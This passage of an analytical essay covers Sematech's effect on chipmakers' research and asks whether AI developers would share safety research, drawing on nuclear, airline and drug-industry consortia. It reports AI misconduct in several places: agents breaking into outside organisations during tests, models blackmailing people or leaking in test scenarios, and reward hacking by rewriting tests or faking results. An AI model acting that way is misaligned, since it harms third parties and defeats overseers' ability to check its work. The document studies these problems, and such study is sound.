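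On this measure, roughly 70% of what a firm learns from an extra chip does not reach a given rival. A firm can still get most of its knowledge from rivals if they make far more chips than it does. Suppose a firm has made 100 million chips and its rivals together have made 400 million. Its experience is equivalent to 100 + 0.3 × 400, or 220 million chips, and more than half of that comes from rivals. The later summary in *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), that most production knowledge stays inside the firm, is true of each extra chip but not of everything a firm knows.

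The estimate depends on the value used for how strongly buyers respond to price. Irwin and Klenow used 1.8, and when they tried values from 1.4 to 2.2, the average weights on other firms' output ranged from 0.19 to 0.40. A more basic weakness is that the study inferred costs from market share. If a firm gained customers because a competitor had a factory fire, its costs would seem to have fallen. The study allowed for lasting differences between firms, but not for every temporary one.

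It also could not show how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs, or they may have swapped know-how, as engineers at steel minimills did. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore have been deliberate exchange.

Experience with one generation of chip clearly helped firms make the next in only two of seven cases, and a generation lasted three to five years. A firm therefore risks little by sharing an old manufacturing recipe, but the recipe is of little use to rivals. They want the current one, which the firm has most reason to hide.

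The public may also benefit from chipmakers keeping their recipes separate. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set research budgets jointly do more research only when spillovers exceed one half, and Irwin and Klenow's figure is about 0.3. The comparison is loose, because the figure measures learning from production and the model covers two firms, while the industry had many more. But it suggests that chipmakers planning their process research jointly might well have done less of it.

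### Members' research budgets

In a 1996 study, Irwin and Klenow examined whether joining Sematech changed how much companies spent on research. Their sample covered 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's fourteen members. It included only firms whose main business was chips, so it left out members such as IBM and AT&T.

Sematech members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. New companies with large research budgets could have caused the faster rise among non-members. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, allowing for its age, its research in the previous year and changes that affected the whole industry. They concluded that membership had reduced research spending by about 1.4 percentage points of sales. The members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research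 in 1991. On this estimate, they would have spent about $300 million more without Sematech.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious problems. The published article had swapped its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been about 0.01. Many of the 71 firms did not make integrated circuits, while all six members were large producers that made a broad range of them.

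Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with more suitable firms, then added 46 companies and extended the period to 1998. The table shows the estimated immediate effect of membership on research spending, in percentage points of sales.

| Firms compared | Period ends | All firms count equally | Larger firms count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71 | 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad chipmakers only | 1993 | −0.21 | −1.35 |
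| Broad and specialised chipmakers | 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| Broad chipmakers only | 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| Broad and specialised chipmakers | 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| The same, plus firms that only design chips | 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

The $300 million figure is much less certain than it looks. Every estimate that gives larger firms more weight shows a fall in members' research, but the size of the fall varies a great deal. The broad chipmakers resemble the members most closely, but the original data included only about a dozen of them, too few for a statistically significant result. When Flamm and Wang corrected for a known bias in this kind of analysis, the margins of error became too large to be useful. They concluded that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research "somewhat", and that the basic model did not fit the industry well.

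### What a smaller budget means

Irwin and Klenow took the fall in members' research spending as a sign that they had stopped duplicating one another's work. They reasoned that spending would have risen if companies had joined mainly to commit to research that benefits everyone. Flamm and Wang replied that a joint commitment can also lower spending when little of the research leaks to other companies. Companies might have saved the $300 million by sharing results or by agreeing to compete less hard on research, and their accounts would look the same in either case.

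Even if the whole saving came from sharing, Sematech's work overlapped only slightly with what members did privately. In Irwin and Klenow's formula, with fourteen identical members and the government paying half, a fall of 1.4 points implies that each dollar Sematech spent replaced about nine cents of each member's own research, or $1.20 across all fourteen.

Productivity data could in principle show whether companies were sharing research or simply doing less of it, since companies that share results should keep improving as fast as before instead of falling behind. Members' output per worker grew by 9.6% a year before 1988 and 13.1% afterwards, while non-members' growth slipped from 9.2% to 8.9%. But productivity at individual firms varies so widely that Irwin and Klenow could not attribute members' faster growth to Sematech. Their adjusted estimates ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage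 points to a gain of 5.8, and the margins of error all included zero.

They also polled all fourteen current and former members, but only five replied. Three said Sematech had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient.

### Returns and share prices

A more direct approach is to compare what members paid for particular projects with what they gained. Flamm and Wang describe a study by Link, Teece and Finan that calculated members' private rate of return on a sample of Sematech projects completed by April 1993. This can show whether those projects were worth the money to members, but it leaves out abandoned ones. The study did not estimate the return to society or the effect on members' own research.

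Studies that quantify companies' returns from collaborative research are rare. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, blamed a belief among consortium managers and member companies that such evaluations would lack rigour. According to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year. An outsider would find it hard to check how much of that improvement Intel would have made anyway.

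Executives at member companies told GAO in 1991 that the most useful research concerned equipment performance, factory design and construction, and raising yield by controlling defects. The first two were among the subjects that members shared. The third suggests that members also found ways to discuss yield without revealing their recipes.

Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation instead used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price otherwise expected and treats the difference as investors' estimate of the news's value. Flamm and Wang report that Sematech's technical announcements strongly raised the value of members that made both chips and larger systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements had little effect on companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Some non-members also seemed to benefit.

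This pattern makes sense if Sematech lowered costs for all its members. Chip sellers would lose much of the saving to price competition, while a computer maker that used its own chips could keep more of it. The shared research would then be valuable without giving any chip seller an advantage over the others, as one would expect of precompetitive work. But investors may have misjudged the announcements, and the small effect on chip sellers could also mean the research did little for them.

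### Subsidies, exchange rates and trade policy

All these results reflect government funding as well as the choice of what to share. The Defense Department paid for nearly half of Sematech's work, so some of what members saved may have been shifted to taxpayers. Members might also have shared less, or left the consortium, if they had paid the full cost from the start.

The dollar fell substantially around the time Sematech began, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also led Japanese companies to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimated that, for 64- and 256-kilobit memory chips, the agreement had about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs. Demand was also shifting from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American companies were stronger.

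Comparing members with non-members removes the effect of these changes only if the changes affected both groups equally. They probably did not, because members were large companies with many products, while most non-members were specialists. If the trade agreement raised members' sales more than non-members', research would have fallen as a share of members' sales even without any cuts to projects.

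The profit figures suggest that something besides sharing was helping members. If Sematech only saved them research costs, their profits should have risen by the amount saved, about 1.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimated a rise of 5–7% of sales relative to non-members. They thought this was broadly consistent with sharing, but the difference is large, and they warned against crediting Sematech with the industry's recovery.

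### Where the line fell

A proper test of the line would compare two consortia that shared different things but had similar members, subsidies and markets. Sematech came closest to this when it switched from processes to tools in 1989. Using a sample of broad and specialised chipmakers, and giving larger firms more weight, Flamm and Wang estimated that membership reduced research spending as a share of sales by 2.1 percentage points in 1988, 2.3 points in 1989–92 and 1.6 points in 1993–97. The 1988 estimate is based on a single year and is too uncertain to compare with the others.

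They also looked at suppliers, where the new money went. Suppliers that joined SEMI/Sematech generally seemed to do more research than those that did not, as expected if the consortium was paying for better machines. But one method showed a decrease instead, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The companies' own decisions are better evidence of whether sharing paid. After federal funding ended in 1996, members kept funding Sematech and contributed more than they had while the government was matching their money. They evidently found it worth the fee to share work on tools while keeping their recipes private.

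Other companies wanted to draw the line between shared and private research differently. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had given up developing processes for more advanced chips to fund equipment companies. They wanted help with process development, the knowledge that the stronger members had most reason to keep private.

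## The argument that AI safety research is precompetitive

Chipmakers kept their recipes private because a better recipe earned them profits at their rivals' expense. Some advocates of cooperation between AI developers think safety research is different. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that competition could start a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that developers could reduce the risk of catastrophe by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources.

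That gives the public a reason to want cooperation. But safety research is precompetitive only if the developers themselves expect to lose little by sharing it. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. *Shared loss.* An accident at one developer harms all of them.
2. *Hidden differences.* Customers seldom choose a model for safety differences they cannot see.
3. *Separability.* A developer can hand over safety knowledge without handing over capability.
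4. *Undiminished effort.* Sharing does not weaken each firm's own work on safety.

Whether safety research can be separated from work that improves the product depends on the technique, because some safety methods also make a model more useful. The other three premises are about how firms compete, and industries that already share safety knowledge provide some evidence on them.

An accident at one company is more likely to hurt every AI developer when customers can't tell which developers are careful, because they may react by avoiding AI altogether. Customers who can tell will switch to a safer company, which then profits from the accident.

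### When one accident harms everyone

American nuclear operators acted on the idea of shared loss after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months. Its leaders told the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, that by April and May many in the industry had seen the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

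INPO collects reports of problems at one plant and passes them to the owners of others. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*, it also passes on solutions that have worked. It inspects plants too. GAO reported in 1991 that INPO's criteria were broader than the regulator's and were aimed at performance above the legal minimum.

The operators had a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that after the accident they realised the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, had in effect made them one another's insurers. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO. If he is right, this would explain why every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, even though membership was voluntary.

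But in 1979 most American utilities were regulated monopolies in their own territories. A safe operator could not win many customers from an unsafe one, so it lost little by helping it. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. Even in the nuclear industry, where companies share a common danger, not all of them want to cooperate. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor start-ups are balking at joining INPO.

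The main objection to the premise is that the loss often falls on the company at fault. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the company eventually recalled 2.5 million vehicles, paid $625 million in compensation and forfeited $900 million to the US government. Drivers who had lost confidence in General Motors could buy a car from another company.

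Whether a developer gains by sharing a safeguard with a rival depends on both effects. Leaving aside anything it receives in return, it gains when

p(S − G) > ΔR

Here p is how much the safeguard lowers the rival's chance of an accident. S is what such an accident would cost the developer that shares the safeguard, for example through stricter laws or lost demand for AI, and G is what that developer would earn from customers who leave the rival. ΔR is the extra profit from keeping the safeguard exclusive, as in von Hippel's model of engineers who trade know-how.

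Suppose sharing a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an accident at a rival by one percentage point. Suppose also that the accident would cost the sharing developer $5 billion but bring it $1 billion worth of the rival's customers. Sharing is then worth $40 million a year, and the developer should share if exclusivity earns it less than that. If the rival's customers were worth $6 billion, the developer would profit from the accident and have no commercial reason to prevent it. These invented figures illustrate why the premise is more convincing for a catastrophe, which might bring restrictions on every developer, than for an ordinary fault in one company's product.

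Events in 2026 provide a small test of whether one developer's safety failure is a loss shared by its rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Axios (September 2026) reported a Senate inquiry into OpenAI specifically. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), but it had its own breaches to address. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several developers looks like a shared loss, but Axios reports that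 it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The companies whose own agents had broken in suffered the clearest harm. This is some evidence that rival firms don't share the harm from failures of this size, but it is weak evidence about a disaster comparable to Three Mile Island.

### What customers can see

Customers can compare what models do well much more easily than they can compare rare failures. Suppose one model completes 60% of a customer's tasks and another completes 50%. Trying about 400 tasks on each would usually reveal the difference. Now suppose the customer wants to be 95% sure that a model does something disastrous less than once in 100,000 tasks. It would have to run about 300,000 tasks without a single disaster, because a model that fails exactly once in 100,000 would still have a 5% chance of passing:

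(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

A developer that has halved its risk of a rare disaster will struggle to prove it to customers, so it gains little by keeping the method secret.

Much of what developers call safety is easier to see, though. Customers notice at once if a model refuses a harmless request. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that safety and reliability are important selling points for corporate customers, and that safer models are often more useful. For example, a technique that stops a model from *reward hacking*, or finding ways to score well without doing the intended task, improves the work customers get, so a developer with such a technique has a good commercial reason to keep it to itself.

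A commenter on the post replied that customers care only about these "prosaic" risks. A catastrophe would affect customers whether or not they had bought the model responsible, so they have little reason to pay more for a model slightly less likely to cause one. The commenter added that even customers who wanted to reduce the risk to humanity should reward a developer for publishing its safety research as well as for doing it.

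The post's author answered that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes its customer's money, and the same behaviour may be a warning of something much worse. This is a good answer, because customers who are indifferent to catastrophic risk may still pay for research that happens to reduce it.

A developer can also profit from a reputation for safety that its customers cannot check. Publishing its safety research helps build that reputation, but it also lets rivals use the same methods, and then the developer can no longer claim to be the only safe one.

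### How airlines pool their close calls

Passengers can't easily compare airlines on safety either, and airlines share a lot of information about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, or ASIAS, in 2007. According to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that holds the data, the programme began with four airlines and now includes 46, which account for over 99% of American airline operations.

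Airlines give ASIAS recordings from their aircraft and voluntary reports from employees about mistakes and hazards. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, each airline signed an agreement giving ASIAS analysts access to data with identifying details removed. In return, the airlines were among the first to receive the analysts' reports and safety benchmarks. They can compare their performance with a combined figure for the industry, much as Sematech's members did with anonymous measures of their factories.

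They joined largely because no airline has enough data alone. MITRE explains that as accidents became rarer, the industry and government needed far more data to find dangers that had not yet caused an accident. *Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the US National Business Aviation Association, makes the same point about smaller operators. If a failure occurs once in a million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year will see it about once in five years, while ten such airlines pooling their data will see it about twice a year.

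According to ASIAS, the industry first took safety measures based entirely on pooled data, without a prior accident or incident, in 2014.

Unless names are removed, a company that reports a failure may be blamed for a problem its rivals also have. NBAA calls confidentiality and non-punitive reporting foundational values of the programme. AI developers would find anonymity harder to preserve, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and a detailed description of a failure might let the others guess whose model had failed.

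### How drug companies share toxicology

Drug companies have gone further than airlines by sharing research methods as well as data. By 2006 many had developed their own laboratory tests to predict whether a drug would harm people, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave them little weight because no independent party had validated them. Eight drug companies joined the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium to solve this problem, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006).

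Each member disclosed the details of its tests, and other members tried to reproduce the results. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit, collected the findings and submitted them to the FDA. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006) reported that members could patent methods from the collaboration but had to give the other members access. In May 2008 American and European regulators accepted seven urine tests for kidney injury from the consortium, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*.

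A company gained little by keeping a test secret if the regulator would not rely on it. The test became more valuable once competitors confirmed it worked.

The European project eTOX, which began in 2010, pooled the results of old animal studies. It came to include 13 drug companies, which hoped to predict earlier which new compounds would be toxic. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, put its funding at €18.7 million over seven years. They note that most of the studies were in paper files or scans, and that data on even a failed compound could be sensitive because its owner might still be working on related ones.

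The companies therefore separated what a compound did from what it was. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe four levels of access:

- *Public:* anyone could obtain the data on request.
- *Non-confidential:* every member of the project could see the compound's chemical structure and its toxic effects.
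- *Confidential:* members could see the toxic effects, while the structure stayed with the owner and an "honest broker", the non-profit company Lhasa Limited.
- *Private:* the owner used the data only to check the project's predictions in-house.

So a member might learn that an unnamed compound had damaged rats' livers at a certain dose without learning how to make it. But hiding the structure made the data less useful, because toxicologists often predict a compound's effects by looking up compounds with similar structures. In August 2014, 515 of the 1,403 substances in the database, or 37%, were confidential. Specialists building prediction software could use the hidden structures if they signed secrecy agreements.

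| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Airlines (ASIAS) | Drug companies (Predictive Safety Testing Consortium) | Drug companies (eTOX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | Faults, solutions and good practices | Flight recordings and employees' reports | Methods for testing drug safety | Results of past animal studies |
| Through whom | An institute they fund | MITRE | The Critical Path Institute | Lhasa Limited |
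| What stays hidden | INPO's reports, from the public | Which airline the data came from | Methods a member does not submit | Structures of confidential compounds |
| Main reason for joining | Fear of another accident | Too little data alone | Regulators' acceptance | Fewer costly failures |

Only the nuclear operators cooperated mainly because one company's accident could hurt the others. The airlines and drug companies cooperated because pooling gave them information or approval that none could easily get alone. AI developers might therefore share some safety research even if one company's accidents do the others little harm.

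The nuclear case also shows that firms can share information with rivals without making it public. The NRC has agreed to treat INPO's reports as proprietary and withhold them from the public. That makes operators more willing to be frank but leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the system works.

### Self-driving cars

Companies developing self-driving cars are reluctant to share crash data, although one company's crash could easily damage public confidence in all of them. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people in the industry and found that companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called the data "the new gold" because the first company to develop solutions from it would be the first to reach the market.

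A self-driving car company can use a recording of a crash to improve the software that is its product, whereas an airline buys its aircraft from a manufacturer and cannot use a recording of a bad landing to build a better one. The interviewees also feared that the way a company stores and labels its data would reveal how its models work.

AI developers resemble airlines when they warn one another that a kind of failure has occurred, but they are closer to the car companies when they share the examples and training methods that would correct it. The warning helps a rival mainly by preventing harm, while the correction may also improve the rival's product.

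Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that policymakers divide the data into tiers, so that companies share what is essential for safety and keep design insights private. Drug companies did something similar by withholding chemical structures. This would be harder for car companies, because the same recording can contain both kinds of information.

### Would sharing weaken each firm's effort?

If developers share safety research, each may be tempted to leave the work to the others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may invest too little in safety because each pays the full cost of its own measures while the benefits spread to everyone. A *public good* is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

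Suppose a safety project costs $60 million and would reduce the expected losses of five developers by $20 million each. The project is worth $100 million to the industry, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $40 million. If all five split the cost, each would pay $12 million and come out $8 million ahead. A developer would do even better if the other four paid and it still received the results.

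In the two-firm model of leaking research, this temptation can outweigh the benefit of sharing. When spillover is low (β = 0.2), research cuts each firm's unit cost by 3.16 without a sharing agreement. If the firms share everything but decide separately how much to contribute, the cut is only 2.86, so both end up slightly worse informed. The model is about production costs and can't predict how much safety research AI developers would do, but the same danger exists wherever firms agree to share results without agreeing on how much research each will do.

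Defenders of sharing can reply that a developer still needs its own researchers to adapt a technique to its models. The chip industry offers some support, since Sematech's members kept large research programmes of their own. INPO saved its members work without making them less safe, as far as anyone can tell. When the NRC endorsed INPO's system for screening reports of plant faults, it noted that operators would no longer need large staffs to sift the data themselves.

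But these organisations also made demands on their members. Sematech charged a fee based on sales, and INPO inspected its members' plants. Companies in eTOX had to report monthly on their progress with each study they were contributing, yet only half had supplied any data by the end of 2012, nearly three years after the project began. A developer that simply publishes its safety research can't make such demands of the rivals who read it.

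*On closed-door AI safety research* acknowledges that keeping safety research secret could have a benefit. If careful developers keep their methods private, the others may have to build their own safety teams. Those teams would probably understand the work better, and building them would leave fewer resources for increasing capability. But several teams would solve the same problem, and companies that did not try would release models without the solution.

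Free-riding also matters less if one company has enough at stake to pay for the research anyway. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about powerful states, but it could also apply to the largest developers. A developer that expected to lose $70 million without the $60 million project would pay for it alone, though it might still try to make its rivals contribute.

### Reasons to hold safety research back

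A developer may also keep safety research private because it expects stricter laws. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies able to comply quickly would gain customers while others caught up. The advantage might be short-lived, since rivals could reproduce the research or find something better in the meantime. By von Hippel's reasoning, a technique would be most valuable to its owner just before a new rule took effect, when rivals had no time to develop their own. Governments could reduce the incentive to keep research private by announcing rules well in advance.

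Some developers may worry about helping less careful rivals, since withholding a safeguard from them might slow them down, particularly if the law required such a safeguard. The post argues that it is still safer if everyone has the technique, because careless companies can operate without it until such a law exists. That seems right for a safeguard that makes existing models less dangerous. It is less convincing if the safeguard would encourage a careless company to release a more powerful model than it would otherwise have risked.

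Cost is another motive for secrecy. A developer that discovers an effective but expensive safeguard may prefer not to publish it, because doing so would invite criticism if the developer did not use it. Its rivals would face the same criticism and might also prefer that the work stay secret. American carmakers were in a similar position with pollution controls.

### What AI developers publish

Developers publish important safety research, including work that reflects badly on their own models. They also leave a good deal unpublished, though most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work was not published. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk was published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was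 describing a much wider range of work, such as preventing hate speech and political manipulation.

Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao said he had not felt such pressure, but he thought his experience might be unusual. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which gathered these accounts, also quotes an unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI who found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

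The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. The embargo could cover safety papers, though it was not aimed specifically at them.

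Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though not always. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh the benefit against the effort.

Research can go unpublished for reasons other than commercial secrecy. According to the post, most of it probably goes unpublished because researchers lack time and many results are only modestly important. Some findings are also dangerous to release, such as a reliable way to bypass a powerful model's safeguards.

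*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the corporate papers it examined dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, and attributed this to business incentives. But only 6% of the academic papers did. Academics have no AI products to protect, so commercial secrecy can explain little of the shortage.

A developer that does publish may get bad press for it. After Anthropic reported that its Claude models had blackmailed people in tests and might contact the authorities about a user's wrongdoing, one reader of the LessWrong post complained that news articles had vilified Claude because Anthropic alone had published such research. Another thought Anthropic had presented the reports to the authorities as a desirable feature, but a third pointed out that the company had called the behaviour "concerning". Either way, the press associated the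 problem with the company that had disclosed it. An airline that reports a close call through ASIAS avoids this risk because its name is removed before anyone else sees the data.

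## Safety research that also improves the product

The argument for sharing AI safety research assumes that a developer can give a rival safety knowledge without improving the rival's model. Whether this holds for a particular method depends on how much the method would lower the rival's risk of causing harm, and how much it would help the rival's model do more, or do the same work more cheaply. Both effects come only from knowledge the rival lacks and would not soon find for itself.

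Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, make a warhead safer but no more powerful. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for these devices. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

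AI safety methods are seldom easy to separate from methods that improve the product. When a safeguard does both, a developer gains more from being the only one to have it. The developer may therefore keep it private, even though sharing it would prevent as many accidents as sharing a safeguard that doesn't improve the product.

### Training on human preferences

Early language models were trained only to continue text, so they often failed to do what a user asked. Developers correct this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the main model until it gives answers that the second model scores highly.

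Safety researchers valued RLHF as a way to teach a model what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. It also made the product much better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

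A rival that lacked the method in 2022 would have gained a lot on both scales by learning it. Frontier developers all know it now, so explaining it to one of them would change little. Sharing a large collection of human comparisons, however, would show rivals what customers like as well as what is safe. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, drew on more than 1.4 million such comparisons, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

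### Do safety tests measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the overlap between safety and capability across many areas of safety research. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 *benchmarks*, or standard tests, of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to combine each model's scores into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

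| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in research on supervising AI) | GPQA | 77.7% |
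| Resists *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A developer could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model.

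If more capable models score better on a safety benchmark, that is a good reason to distrust some claims of progress on safety, but it does not show that a method for raising the score would make a rival's model more capable. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, while another answers 90% correctly and always says it is 90% sure. Both judge their own reliability perfectly. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and the weaker model gets 0.24 while the stronger one gets 0.09. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between good Brier scores and accuracy. Yet a technique that corrected a model's overconfidence would improve its Brier score without teaching it any new facts.

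### What later studies found

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies have had more mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often had more in common with capability tests than with other tests of the same subject. One widely reported bias test ranked models much as reasoning tests did. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other.

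Some of the correlations may reflect how researchers mark the tests. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model to mark answers than if both claimed to measure the same thing.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. The more knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But among 21 models, they were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (the correlation between knowledge and avoiding such choices was −0.44). This correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models. With a similar expansion, the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation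 of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This finding bears more directly on sharing because it suggests that some developers know ways to make models safer that rivals with similarly capable models don't. But the companies may instead have made different choices, such as accepting more refusals, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

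Evidence about the methods themselves is harder to find. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents' failures, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict. This suggests that at least some safety methods can be separated from general capability improvements, but whether a particular method can be depends on how it works.

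### Fixes for reward hacking

A developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can learn to rewrite the tests, or to produce the expected answers without doing the calculation. The developer can respond by hiding the tests, adding checks that are harder to fool, or training the model on examples in which it does what the user wanted.

Stopping a model from cheating on tests makes it safer, since a model that has learned to cheat may also mislead the people overseeing it. It also gives customers better work, and may help the developer train later models, because rewards are of little use for teaching difficult tasks if the model can collect them by cheating.

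Chen and colleagues tested fixes for reward hacking and nine other failures, and rejected any that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Sharing a fix that passed this check could still hurt a firm commercially, because a coding model could keep the same scores and become far more useful once it stops faking its results.

### Supervising work that people cannot easily check

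A person can check a short summary against the original article, but may miss an error in a long program. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways to supervise such work, including work by models smarter than people, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains. For example, one model might search another's program for flaws and show them to a person, who then has to check only those. The developer could reward the programming model when this check finds no flaws.

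The same oversight procedure can catch sabotage and teach a model to write better programs. A developer needs this kind of feedback to keep improving its models once people can no longer reliably grade their work, so a rival could gain a great deal from the procedure. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods are really general capability research, because scores on the benchmarks used to study them closely track capability. But those benchmarks only measure whether answers are correct. To find out whether an oversight method makes a model safer, researchers would need to test it on a model that was trying to hide its mistakes.

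The safety benefit could be very large but is uncertain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that when AI agents do research that is hard to supervise, both people and agents may miss systematic errors. A developer could then be wrongly confident that its model is safe.

### Filters against biological misuse

A misuse filter can be a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that might help someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't make the main model more capable. The −87.5% correlation in *Safetywashing* suggests that a rival will need such a filter more as its model improves, because more capable models know more about dangerous biology.

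Even so, a better filter has some commercial value. If customers send 10 million harmless requests a day, cutting the share wrongly blocked from 1% to 0.1% reduces the number blocked from 100,000 to 10,000. A rival that received the better filter would have a more useful product, especially for biologists.

Sharing the filter's training examples requires more care than sharing its design. A collection of dangerous questions and answers could help an attacker, so a developer might share it with a few rivals under strict conditions but not publish it.

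The table rates the four methods on both scales. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has given one of these methods to some developers, withheld it from others and compared the results.

| Method | Lowers a rival's risk | Improves a rival's product | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training in 2022 | Moderately | Greatly | People prefer competent answers as well as harmless ones |
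| Preference training today | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Rivals already use it |
| Fixes for reward hacking | Moderately | Greatly | The model does the work instead of faking it |
| Scalable oversight | Perhaps greatly | Perhaps greatly | Better checking also provides better training |
| Filters against biological misuse | Greatly | Slightly | They block answers but add no ability |

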